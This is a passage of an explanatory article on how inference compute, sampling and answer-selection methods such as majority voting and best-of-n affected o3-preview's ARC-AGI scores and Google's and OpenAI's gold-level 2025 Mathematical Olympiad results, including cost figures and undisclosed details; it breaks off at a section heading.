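# High-compute inference configurations behind o3's ARC-AGI scores and the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad golds

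## How one set of weights can produce different scores

An AI model's score on a test depends on the model and on how much computation goes into each answer. Some of the best-known results of 2024 and 2025 came from runs that used far more computation than any customer could buy. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 received two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI, a test made of grid puzzles. It scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. The version available to subscribers from 1 August reached only bronze level on the same problems in Google's own evaluation. Google's *Try Deep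 Think in the Gemini app* (2025) calls it a faster "variation" of the gold-medal model.

### Weights and configuration

Training sets a language model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model answers. Given a text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice is random, the same weights can produce different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. One complete attempt at a task is called a sample.

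Reasoning models such as o3 and Deep Think produce a chain of thought before they answer. This is intermediate working, often very long, in which the model can try an approach, check it and drop it. Every token of this working requires computation. Inference compute is all the computation used to produce an answer, as opposed to the computation used in training.

Developers can increase inference compute in two ways. Serial compute makes one attempt longer, so that later steps can correct earlier ones. Parallel compute produces several attempts at the same task, which can run simultaneously, so more attempts need not take longer. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. The company stressed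 that the longer thinking came from "the very same model". In a separate experiment, its researchers used the equivalent of 256 samples on each question, with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, and had a scoring model choose among the results. Claude scored 84.8% this way on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The commercially available version did not offer parallel sampling.

The configuration is everything fixed for a run other than the weights, including the number of samples, the length of the reasoning, the prompts, the tools, the time limit and the rule for choosing an answer. Many configurations include a scaffold, a program that prompts the model repeatedly and passes results from one call to the next.

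An early ARC-AGI result shows how much the configuration can change a model's score. With the foundation's standard prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% on the public puzzles and 5% on an unpublished set. Ryan Greenblatt had the same model write 2,048 small programs for each puzzle, tested which ones reproduced the puzzle's worked examples, and reached 43%. Some of the jump came from different prompts and the switch to writing code, so it can't all be attributed to compute. But Greenblatt also varied the number of programs, and accuracy rose with the logarithm of that number. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which recounts the experiment, concludes that there is no objective way to report a single score once systems can use varying amounts of compute.

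### Turning many samples into one answer

A test grades what a system submits, so a run with 1,024 samples needs a selection rule to turn them into an answer. The simplest is majority vote. As *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) describes it, the model generates several chains of thought independently, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the most frequent answer wins. This requires no extra training and no judge.

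In majority voting, the winning answer does not need more than half the votes. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer found in only 20% of samples can win if the wrong answers all differ. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that if the right answer is the most likely single answer, the probability that the vote picks it approaches 1 as samples accumulate. If some wrong answer is more likely, that probability approaches 0.

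Suppose the right answer appears in 40% of samples and six wrong answers appear in 10% each. A vote over 6 samples picks the right answer about 63% of the time, if ties are broken at random. With 100 samples, the right answer gets 40 votes on average and each wrong answer gets 10, so the vote picks a wrong answer less than once in a thousand runs.

Now suppose the right answer appears in 30% of samples, one wrong answer appears in 35%, and the remaining samples scatter too widely to matter. With 6 samples, the wrong answer leads 46% of the time, the right answer leads 34% of the time, and they tie in the rest. With 1,024 samples, the wrong answer gets 358 votes on average and the right answer gets 307. That lead of 51 is about twice the typical random fluctuation in the gap, which is 26 votes, so the wrong answer wins about 98% of the time. The 1,024-sample vote is therefore right only about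 2% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. Adding samples favors the wrong answer because its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the fluctuation grows only with the square root of that number.

Real tests mix both kinds of problem, so an average can hide the losses. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% because a few questions gained a great deal. That rate may not carry over to a much stronger model with long chains of thought, whose most likely answer will more often be right, but the mechanism is the same at any size. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that accuracy under voting levels off at the share of problems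 on which the model's most common answer is correct, and puts that point at a few dozen samples. The vote takes longer to settle when the top two answers are almost equally likely. In the example with 30% and 35%, the wrong answer wins only about 73% of the time when 100 samples vote.

Best-of-n uses a judge, often the same model under a different prompt, to pick one of the model's n samples instead of taking a vote. A right answer can therefore win even if it appears only once, which is why *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) finds that best-of-n benefits from varied attempts, while voting benefits from agreement. The result then depends on how well the judge chooses. In some fields, the judging can be done mechanically by a verifier, a check that accepts or rejects each sample. For example, a proof assistant can check a formal proof, and a test suite can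 check a program. Greenblatt's check against the worked examples was also a verifier, but an imperfect one, since a program can reproduce the examples and still fail on the new grid.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what such imperfection costs. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, t the share of right samples that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong samples that it accepts. If the system submits one of the accepted samples at random, its chance of being right can never exceed

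tp / (tp + f(1 − p)),

however many samples it draws. Take a verifier that accepts every right sample and one wrong sample in ten. On a problem with p = 0.3 the ceiling is 81%. On a harder one with p = 0.05 it is 34%, because most of what the verifier lets through is wrong.

With a perfect verifier, a system succeeds whenever at least one sample is right. Researchers call the chance of that pass@k, where k is the number of samples. If the samples are independent and each is right with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

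pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the problem on which 30% of samples give the right answer, pass@6 is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%, but a vote over the same six samples is right less than half the time. Computing pass@k requires the answer key. Without that key or a sound verifier, the system cannot identify which of its six samples to submit.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Iyengar reports that samples from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained a right answer for 98% of problems, while the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), voting and two methods based on a learned scoring model all stopped improving at around 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one right sample kept rising past 95%.

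The pass@k formula holds for one problem at a time. On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of attempts on average, and putting 0.27 into the formula with k = 10 gives 96%. Applying the formula to each problem's measured rate and averaging the results gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Careful studies therefore average in this second way, and they estimate pass@k from samples rather than guessing p. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard estimate from n samples, of which c are right, as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the fraction of all possible groups of k samples that include at least one right answer.

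A system can also merge its drafts instead of choosing among them. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google's version, called parallel thinking, in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. A merged solution can take its opening from one draft and its key step from another, so it may be right even when every draft is incomplete. The system's score can therefore exceed the pass@k of its drafts.

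### The two tests

The o3 scores come from ARC-AGI-1, the first edition of the test. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new grid, with every cell correct. The o3 testing covered 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 "semi-private" tasks. The foundation does not publish the semi-private tasks, but they are not wholly secret, because testing a company's model generally means sending them to the company's servers. The scores of 75.7% and 87.5% are for the semi-private tasks.

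A solver may submit two answers for each test grid, and only one has to be correct. If a system submits its two most frequent answers, the problem with the right answer in 30% of samples and a wrong one in 35% becomes a near-certain success at 1,024 samples, because the second most frequent answer is also submitted. Grids also suit voting because a cell-by-cell comparison shows whether two answers are the same.

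The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth up to 7 points each, for a total of 42. Contestants work alone in two sessions of four and a half hours on consecutive days, with three problems in each. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) ban books, calculators and computers from the room. Contestants must write full proofs, which human markers grade. According to the research group Epoch AI (2025), a correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 of the 7 points, so voting on final answers is of little use. Two correct proofs of the same statement may also have almost no wording in common, so a system that drafts several proofs has to judge or merge them.

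Medal cut-offs depend on how the students do in a given year. The IMO's *Results* page lists the 2025 cut-offs as 19 points for bronze, 28 for silver and 35 for gold, which 72 of the 630 contestants reached. In 2024 the gold cut-off was 29. Google's system scored exactly 35 in 2025, the equivalent of five perfect solutions. Four perfect solutions would have scored 28 and earned silver.

### Three readings of a headline score

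ARC Prize presented its two results as one o3 tested at two levels of compute. Google called the Deep Think that subscribers got a "variation" of the one that won gold, which leaves unclear whether the two had the same weights and differed only in how long they could work. Much of the disagreement over such results is about what produced the score.

The score can be read as describing the model people can use, with the costly configuration as a detail of how the company ran the test. It can also be read as describing a separate, more expensive system, consisting of the weights and everything around them, which customers never had. A third reading is that the score measures what the weights can achieve under favourable conditions, whether or not anyone sells access to those conditions.

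## The two o3 scores on ARC-AGI and the o3 that was released

OpenAI chose the two sample sizes, 6 and 1,024, for ARC Prize's December 2024 test of o3. The foundation has since named the model o3-preview, because the o3 that OpenAI put on sale in April 2025 turned out to be a different one. ARC Prize currently gives these figures for the four runs:

| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Total cost | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
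|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $26 | 1.3 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 | 13.8 |
| Public (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 | not given |
| Public (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 | not given |

In the foundation's table, "high" and "low" refer to efficiency, so the 6-sample runs are "high" and the 1,024-sample runs are "low". Most other writers use the labels for compute, so "o3 low" usually means the 6-sample run.

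### What the extra compute bought

ARC Prize described the larger configuration as using 172 times the compute of the smaller one. On the 100 semi-private tasks, the smaller run used 33.5 million tokens with 6 samples per task, and the larger run used 5.7 billion tokens with 1,024 samples per task. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so all of the additional compute went into more samples rather than longer ones. The number of samples rose by a factor of 1,024/6, or about 171, which matches ARC Prize's figure to within the rounding of the published totals. The larger run took about eleven times as long per task for 170 times the tokens, so many of its samples must have run at the same time.

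Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford University, estimated that a single attempt produced about 137 pages of text. At 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the model produced some 43 million words for each one, close to the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The public runs do not fit this pattern. The 6-sample run works out at about 46,000 tokens per sample and the 1,024-sample run at about 23,000, so the larger run used only 86 times as many tokens as the smaller. ARC Prize has not explained why. The first figure is almost exactly double the second, which looks more like a difference in counting than a change in how the model reasoned. For instance, one row might include the tokens for both answers a solver may submit, and the other the tokens for only one. If the 1,024-sample run used 46,000 tokens per sample, its total was about 19 billion, and its cost in the table should also double.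 The semi-private rows agree with each other and with the "172x" figure, so they are the safer basis for calculation.

The 6-sample run used fewer tokens per sample on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones (46,000 against 56,000), which is less surprising because the public tasks seem to be easier. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported signs of this in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, for example, scored 21% on the public set and 14% on the semi-private one. Under its current testing policy, the foundation expects public scores to be higher and accepts a gap of up to 10 points. o3-preview's gap was 7.1 points with 6 samples and 4.0 with 1,024.

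Going from 6 samples to 1,024 raised the score on the semi-private tasks by 11.8 points. The failure rate fell by about half on both sets of tasks, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private set and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public set. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 11.8 points from a 170-fold increase is about 5 points for each tenfold increase, or 1.6 for each doubling.

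A test of 100 tasks is too small to measure that rate precisely. If the tasks are treated as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is 4.3 points for the score of 75.7% and 3.3 points for 87.5%. The standard error of the gain would be 5.4 points if the two runs had used separate sets of tasks, but they used the same tasks, so some of the chance error cancels. If the larger run solved everything that the smaller one did and about 12 tasks more, the standard error of the gain falls to about 3.2 points. Even on that favourable assumption, anything from roughly 2 to 8 points per tenfold increase would fit the data. The evidence that there was a gain at all is much stronger, because the improvement of 8.7 points on the 400 public tasks is more than three times its standard error, even if no chance error cancels.

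The two scores also don't show how accuracy changed between 6 and 1,024 samples, and ARC Prize published no intermediate score. Under plain majority voting, accuracy tends to level off after a few dozen samples, as the previous section described. Most of the 11.8-point gain might therefore have come by the fiftieth sample, with the other 974 adding almost nothing. ARC Prize also published no single-sample score, so whatever o3-preview gained from using six samples instead of one can't be separated from the 75.7%.

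François Chollet, who created the test and co-founded ARC Prize, argued in the announcement that brute force could not explain the scores, because no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to the same level. The figures are consistent with his argument, since o3-preview needed only 6 samples to achieve most of the gain from GPT-4o's 5% to its own high of 87.5%. They don't show how much of that gain came from better weights and how much from the 56,000 tokens of reasoning in each attempt.

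### Three prices for the same tokens

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the model never had a price. ARC Prize calculated every cost figure by multiplying the token count by the price of another OpenAI model, and it has twice changed which model's price it uses.

In December 2024, ARC Prize put the cost of the 6-sample public run at $6,677. The run used 111 million tokens, so it cost about $60 per million, which Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) gives as the output price of o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. ARC Prize left the cost of the 1,024-sample runs out of its table because, it said, OpenAI had not settled the pricing. An estimate of about $3,400 per puzzle still circulated. It follows from the o1 price, since each semi-private task in those runs took 57 million tokens, which would cost $3,420 at $60 per million.

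On 24 March 2025 the foundation switched to o1-pro's price, which was ten times as high. The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer comparison because of how much compute o3 used while answering, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025). The estimate for the 6-sample run rose from $20 per task to $200. For the 1,024-sample run, Dataconomy reported about $30,000 per task, while the foundation's paper on the second edition of the test, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), gave $20,000. At $600 per million tokens, the run's token count gives $34,200 per task.

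On 10 December 2025 the foundation changed the price again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro, a costlier version of the released o3. Three of the table's four rows match that price exactly, but the $66,772 for the 6-sample public run still uses the March price of about $600 per million for its 111 million tokens. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per task. As the table stands, the 6-sample configuration appears to cost six times as much per public task as per semi-private task, although it used fewer tokens per public task.

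Applying each price to the same token counts gives:

| Price per million tokens | 6 samples, 100 semi-private tasks | 6 samples, all 500 tasks | 1,024 samples, 100 semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $2,010 | $8,670 | $342,000 |
| $600 (March 2025) | $20,100 | $86,700 | $3,420,000 |
| $80 (December 2025) | $2,680 | $11,560 | $456,000 |

The public leaderboard had a cost limit of $10,000, and whether the 75.7% score qualified depends on which price is used. ARC Prize ranked it first because the run came in under the limit, but at the March price the semi-private tasks alone would have cost twice the limit. The foundation did apply the limit to the other score, from the 1,024-sample run. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that this result had disappeared from the chart, which according to a note there included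 only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. But a few months later ARC Prize still listed 75.7% as the top score in a published comparison, at $200 per task, or $20,000 for the 100 tasks.

Whether the runs met the cost limit also depends on which version of the rule applies. Interconnects quotes the 2024 version, under which $10,000 had to cover all 500 tasks, public and semi-private. The two 6-sample runs together meet that limit at $60 per million tokens but not at $80. ARC Prize's current policy applies the cap to each semi-private run separately, and the 6-sample run, at $2,680, is well within it. The 1,024-sample run exceeds the limit under either version, since its tokens would have had to cost less than about $1.75 per million to meet it.

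Comparisons between models also depend on the price. In January 2025, Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that OpenAI's o1 and o3 could not be compared like for like on the chart of scores against cost, because they had never run at the same cost. At the original prices, o3 still seemed to break from o1's trend. After the March revision, Ord found it barely above that trend, though neither model had changed. In December 2025, ARC Prize announced in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that a newer model had passed o3-preview's score about 390 times more cheaply. That ratio depends on the $80 price, and at $600 it would have been about 2,900.

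ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task to solve these puzzles, and o3-preview cost more than three times that at all three prices, even with 6 samples.

### How 1,024 samples became an answer

ARC Prize grades at most two answers per test grid, so the 87.5% score is not pass@1,024. OpenAI has not said how it selected those answers from the 1,024 attempts.

ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published six months later, came closest to disclosing how o3-preview's samples were combined. In it, the foundation recalled that OpenAI had told it to set a parameter for the number of samples as well as the usual one for reasoning effort. It gave this as an example of a general technique, parallel sampling followed by "voting" or consensus. The parameter suggests that OpenAI's own software combined the samples and that the foundation's testers saw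 only the combined output. But the passage describes industry practice and does not name the rule that o3-preview used.

In his announcement, Chollet had proposed, as speculation, that o3 used a more elaborate method, searching through possible chains of thought in a way "not too dissimilar" to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Such a search extends several partial lines of reasoning, uses an evaluator model to judge them along the way, and puts more computation into the promising ones. Chollet thought a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens because the model had to explore a huge number of paths and back out of many of them.

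Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thought that no search was necessary. Lambert read a cost of about $5,000 per puzzle off the foundation's chart and divided it by o1's price to get roughly 80 million tokens, far too many for one response. Dividing that by 1,024 gave about 78,000, a believable length for one chain of thought. Lambert later noticed that the foundation had published token totals, which gave an even more ordinary 55,000. Lambert inferred that OpenAI had drawn independent samples and taken a majority vote. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 had already shown majority-vote scores over 64 samples, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had reported that o1 pro chose the most common of several parallel answers. OpenAI employees had also described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

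The token counts support Lambert on the main point. The tens of millions of tokens per puzzle come from 1,024 attempts of ordinary length, so they need no special explanation. Independent attempts would also have the same average length whether there were 6 of them or 1,024, as they do in the semi-private rows. A search that dropped weak lines early could produce the same totals, but only by coincidence or by design. The counts are much less informative about what happened after the attempts were complete. A judge that read the finished attempts and picked one would produce almost the same totals as a vote, particularly if the foundation counted only the tokens that the model wrote. Majority voting is the most likely rule, given OpenAI's earlier practice, but this is an inference.

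It is also unclear how the two permitted answers to each task were chosen. *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) describes ARC Prize's procedure as two independent runs on each task, with credit if either is correct. If that applied to o3-preview, each answer could have come from a separate vote over its own samples. Alternatively, OpenAI could have submitted the two most frequent answers from a single pool. The second method does better on puzzles where the right answer is a close second, because two separate votes over large pools would usually return the same wrong grid.

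### The April 2025 retest

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed to ARC Prize that it was not the model from December. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported a retest of the released o3 at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning effort changes serial compute, whereas the two December configurations differed only in parallel compute. "Low" in the retest is therefore unrelated to "low compute" in December, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* and other coverage compared the two pairs of scores as if they were on one scale.

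On the same semi-private set, the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and the foundation marked the other seven as wrong. If the model had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, still well short of 75.7%. The 22.7-point gap between 53% and 75.7% is more than three times its standard error, so luck in the choice of tasks does not explain it.

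At high effort, most requests failed or timed out. The model answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got about 30 of them (82%) right. Its score on the full set would therefore have been between 30%, if it had failed all the other tasks, and 93%, if it had solved them all. The true figure was very unlikely to be near the top of that range, because faster answers were more often correct and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that models using less compute had also failed. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard and called 82% an upper bound at best.

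A full run was completed within a couple of months. The foundation's comparison of reasoning systems lists the released o3 at 60.8% with high effort, for $0.50 per task. If the first 37 tasks came out as they had in April, the model solved just under half of the remaining 63. Its overall score was about 15 points below the December model's 6-sample score and 27 below its 1,024-sample score. The 82% from April, taken at face value, would have wrongly suggested that the released o3 could match the December model if given enough time to reason. The timeouts had come partly from the way the foundation's software waited for each answer, a problem the foundation also had with other companies' models.

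### What changed between the two models

The April post lists five differences between o3-preview and the released o3, mostly on OpenAI's word:

- The released o3 is a different model. The Decoder adds, from the company's explanation to ARC Prize, that it has a different architecture and is smaller overall.
- The released o3 can take images as input, while o3-preview handled only text.
- OpenAI does not offer the amount of inference compute that o3-preview used, and users "should not expect identical results".
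- OpenAI trained o3-preview on part of ARC-AGI-1. It says it did not train the released o3 directly on the test's data, though ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure likely, since many of the tasks are public.
- OpenAI fine-tuned the released o3 for chat and for use in products, which brought "different strengths and weaknesses".

o3's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 public training set, according to the December announcement. The April post says only 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". The public training set has 400 tasks, so o3 trained on about 300, separate from the 500 on which ARC Prize scored it. Ord's thread says 75% of the public test set, which would be far more serious but is not what OpenAI disclosed. A later section discusses how much the 300 tasks helped. ARC Prize said in December that it had not tested a version of o3 trained without them.

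The ability to read images cannot have directly affected the retest if the foundation supplied the grids as text, as Beger and colleagues say was done in earlier evaluations of o3. But training a model to handle images changes its weights, which could have raised or lowered its scores on text as well. Beger and colleagues also tested the released o3 on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format. At medium effort and without tools, it solved 77.1% of tasks given as text and 5.6% of the same tasks given as images.

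Compute certainly accounts for some of the released model's range, since raising its reasoning effort from low to high raised its score from 41% to 60.8%. At high effort, o3-pro cost $4.16 per task, about eight times as much, and scored 59.3%, a difference well within the sampling error. This is weak evidence against the idea that the released model would have matched o3-preview with a larger budget, because OpenAI has not published how o3-pro uses its extra compute, and neither model ran with 6 or 1,024 samples of 56,000 tokens each. Matching the token counts would not have made the comparison fair either, since a smaller model does less computation per token.

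Several conditions changed between ARC Prize's December and April tests. The model tested in April had different weights, was trained on different data, was tuned for a different purpose, and used less compute. The 22.7-point drop to medium effort, or the 14.9-point drop to high effort, is the combined effect of all these changes, some of which may have partly offset others. Separating them would take at least one run in which a single condition changed, such as o3-preview with the released model's compute budget, or the same weights with and without the ARC training tasks. Outside researchers could draw many samples from the released o3 and take a vote, but only OpenAI could run o3-preview. In October 2025, six months after the retest, Beger and colleagues wrote that the reasons for the discrepancy "are not known".

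## How Google and OpenAI reached gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

ARC Prize published sample counts and token totals for o3-preview, so outsiders could estimate how much compute its scores required. Google and OpenAI published no such figures for the systems that reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Each company released its system's proofs and a short description of its method, with very little about scale.

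Google's and OpenAI's systems each earned full marks on problems 1 to 5 and no points on problem 6. Both finished with 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold cut-off.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | Unnamed experimental reasoning model |
| Time | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two 4.5-hour sessions |
| Tools | Natural language throughout; no statement about tools | No tools, no internet |
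| Inference method | Parallel thinking | Hours of reasoning, plus parallel compute with a "multi-agent component" |
| Added training | Reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data; a corpus of good solutions | General-purpose reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to verify |
| Instructions | General hints on Olympiad problems | Not disclosed |
| Markers | Official IMO coordinators | Three former medallists per proof |
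| Samples, tokens, cost, selection rule | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### Google's system

Google's 2024 entry, which combined the systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the systems then ran for two to three days. Luong and Lockhart reported that in 2025 Deep Think worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so no translation was needed. Their account leaves some doubt about whether the model could run code during the contest. OpenAI explicitly said that its own system could not.

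Google disclosed changes to both the weights and the configuration. It trained this version further, with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more theorem-proving and problem-solving data. During the contest, the model used parallel thinking to combine several solutions, and its instructions included general tips on approaching Olympiad problems. Google also gave the model "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions", which could mean that it was trained on the corpus or that it could consult the corpus while answering. Training is more likely, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers the version that subscribers later received, uses nearly the same words under the heading of training data.

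A Google representative said the company had used AlphaProof, its older system, to generate some of Deep Think's training data, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

Google had also built its own practice exams. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 400 problems with short answers and another of 60 that require full proofs, 30 basic and 30 advanced. Before the Olympiad, human experts graded 170 internal systems on the advanced proofs. Google's researchers could use this feedback to keep whatever happened to do well on those 30 problems, so the gold-medal version's later scores on them may be somewhat inflated. The medal result doesn't have this problem because the 2025 Olympiad problems were new.

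### OpenAI's system

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, two days before Google. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes posts by the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who described an experimental model that had sat the exam under the contestants' rules. Wei's colleague Noam Brown wrote that the team had not built the model specifically for the Olympiad and that it "thinks for hours", whereas o1 had thought for seconds. Wei added that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

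OpenAI's team said its result came mostly from progress in training models on tasks that are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A program can check answers instantly on the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but an Olympiad proof runs to pages and takes experts hours to grade. Brown said that new general-purpose techniques had made models much better at such tasks, but OpenAI did not explain how it scored proofs during training.

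OpenAI's core team consisted of Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu, and its final push took about two months, according to Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Brown said in the interview that the team had the model think for a very long time and also scaled up parallel compute. He added that "there's a multi-agent component to that", but declined to go into the techniques. He had already told Reuters that the system ran numerous lines of reasoning simultaneously. According to the version of the Reuters story in GDN Online, he would not say how much the computation cost, but called it "very expensive".

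A multi-agent system runs several copies of a model on one task. The copies can work separately and have a judge choose among their answers, divide up the problem, or criticise and revise each other's drafts. Brown's description fits all of these, so OpenAI's run may have resembled o3-preview's 1,024 attempts, Google's merging of drafts, or neither. Another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, called the system a next-word prediction machine with "no tools no nothing". That may well be true of each copy, but something also had to start the copies and turn their work into one proof per problem.

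The team entered the problems at around 1 a.m., after the students had finished and the questions had appeared online. Hsu made sure the systems stayed stable. Wei read the model's partial progress while it worked and checked the finished proofs by hand before sending them to the graders. Neither described intervening in the model's work. The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs to be more readable, but published the originals, in their clipped, note-like sentences.

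Hsu said the team "threw a lot of compute" at problem 6 and got back "No answer". This didn't affect the score, since a wrong proof would also have earned nothing. But it suggests that the system had some way of telling bad drafts from good ones, which would have helped it choose what to submit on the other five problems. Epoch AI found OpenAI's account plausible in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), because language models are fairly good at judging solutions to competition problems. Hsu's remark also hints that the system used more compute on some problems than on others. If so, even a published total would not show how much compute each solution took.

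### Who marked the proofs

Google took part in an official programme in which IMO coordinators graded AI systems' answers by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI did not take part and instead hired former Olympiad medallists to grade its proofs. Three of them graded each proof independently, and the scores became final once all three agreed. Willison quotes Brown as saying that the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to invite it to a version of the contest in Lean, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language.

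Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, argued that OpenAI could not claim a medal on that basis. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, he pointed out that the official marking guideline is not public and that losing one point would have meant silver. This is a fair objection to the word "medal", and OpenAI's score of exactly 35 does depend on all five proofs deserving full marks. But the proofs are public, and Epoch AI, which went through both companies' solutions, described the five problems as solved without a logical gap. There is therefore little reason to doubt OpenAI's 35, even though no official awarded it.

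Google's announcement ends with a note that the IMO confirmed the answers as complete and correct but did not review the system, the process or the underlying model. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, IMO president Gregor Dolinar said that the organisation could not validate the methods, including the amount of compute, any human involvement, or whether the results were reproducible.

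In late June, shortly before the contest, Joseph Myers had proposed a stricter standard on the forum of the Lean community (2025). He wanted the AI's answers assessed by coordinators who had marked students' work on the same problems. If the AI made many attempts, he wanted it to choose which ones to submit, rather than have people pick the best of a hundred. Google met the first condition. The only evidence that either company met the second is its own description of a model that combined or coordinated its attempts before answering.

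### What a 4.5-hour limit leaves open

Neither company disclosed how many samples its system drew, how many tokens it used in total, what the run cost or how it chose the proofs to submit. They may not have published their prompts either. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, who had compared several of the published solutions, did not know of anywhere that either company had posted its prompts.

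Both companies gave a time limit of 4.5 hours. This limits the total work a student can do, but for a model it caps only serial compute, the length of any one line of reasoning.

The o3-preview runs can illustrate the possible scale, but they don't show what Google or OpenAI spent. Samples in those runs averaged about 56,000 tokens, and the 1,024-sample configuration took 13.8 minutes per puzzle. If all the samples ran at once, each was generated at about 68 tokens per second. At that rate, a single chain of thought would reach 1.1 million tokens in 4.5 hours, and 1,024 parallel chains would produce 1.1 billion. At $60 to $80 per million tokens, the parallel chains would cost between $67,000 and $90,000 per problem. With enough chips, either company could have run ten chains or a hundred thousand and truthfully reported the same time.

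The deadline limits how many steps can run in sequence. Judging can start only after a draft is written, and revision only after judging. If drafting took 90 minutes and judging took 30, only two full rounds would fit into a session. Each round, however, could include as many parallel drafts as the hardware allowed.

The time limit is also looser for a machine because it can work on all three of a session's problems at once and give each the full four and a half hours. A student has an average of 90 minutes per problem. Neither company said whether its system worked this way. The mathematician Terence Tao objects to comparing such results with the students' because of differences of this kind, as a later section discusses.

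Google later published some evidence that the amount of compute mattered. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) plots the July 2025 gold version's score on the advanced proof problems against inference compute on a logarithmic scale. The score rises steadily as compute grows. The post gives no absolute amounts of compute, so readers can't tell where on the curve the Olympiad run was.

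### The version that subscribers received

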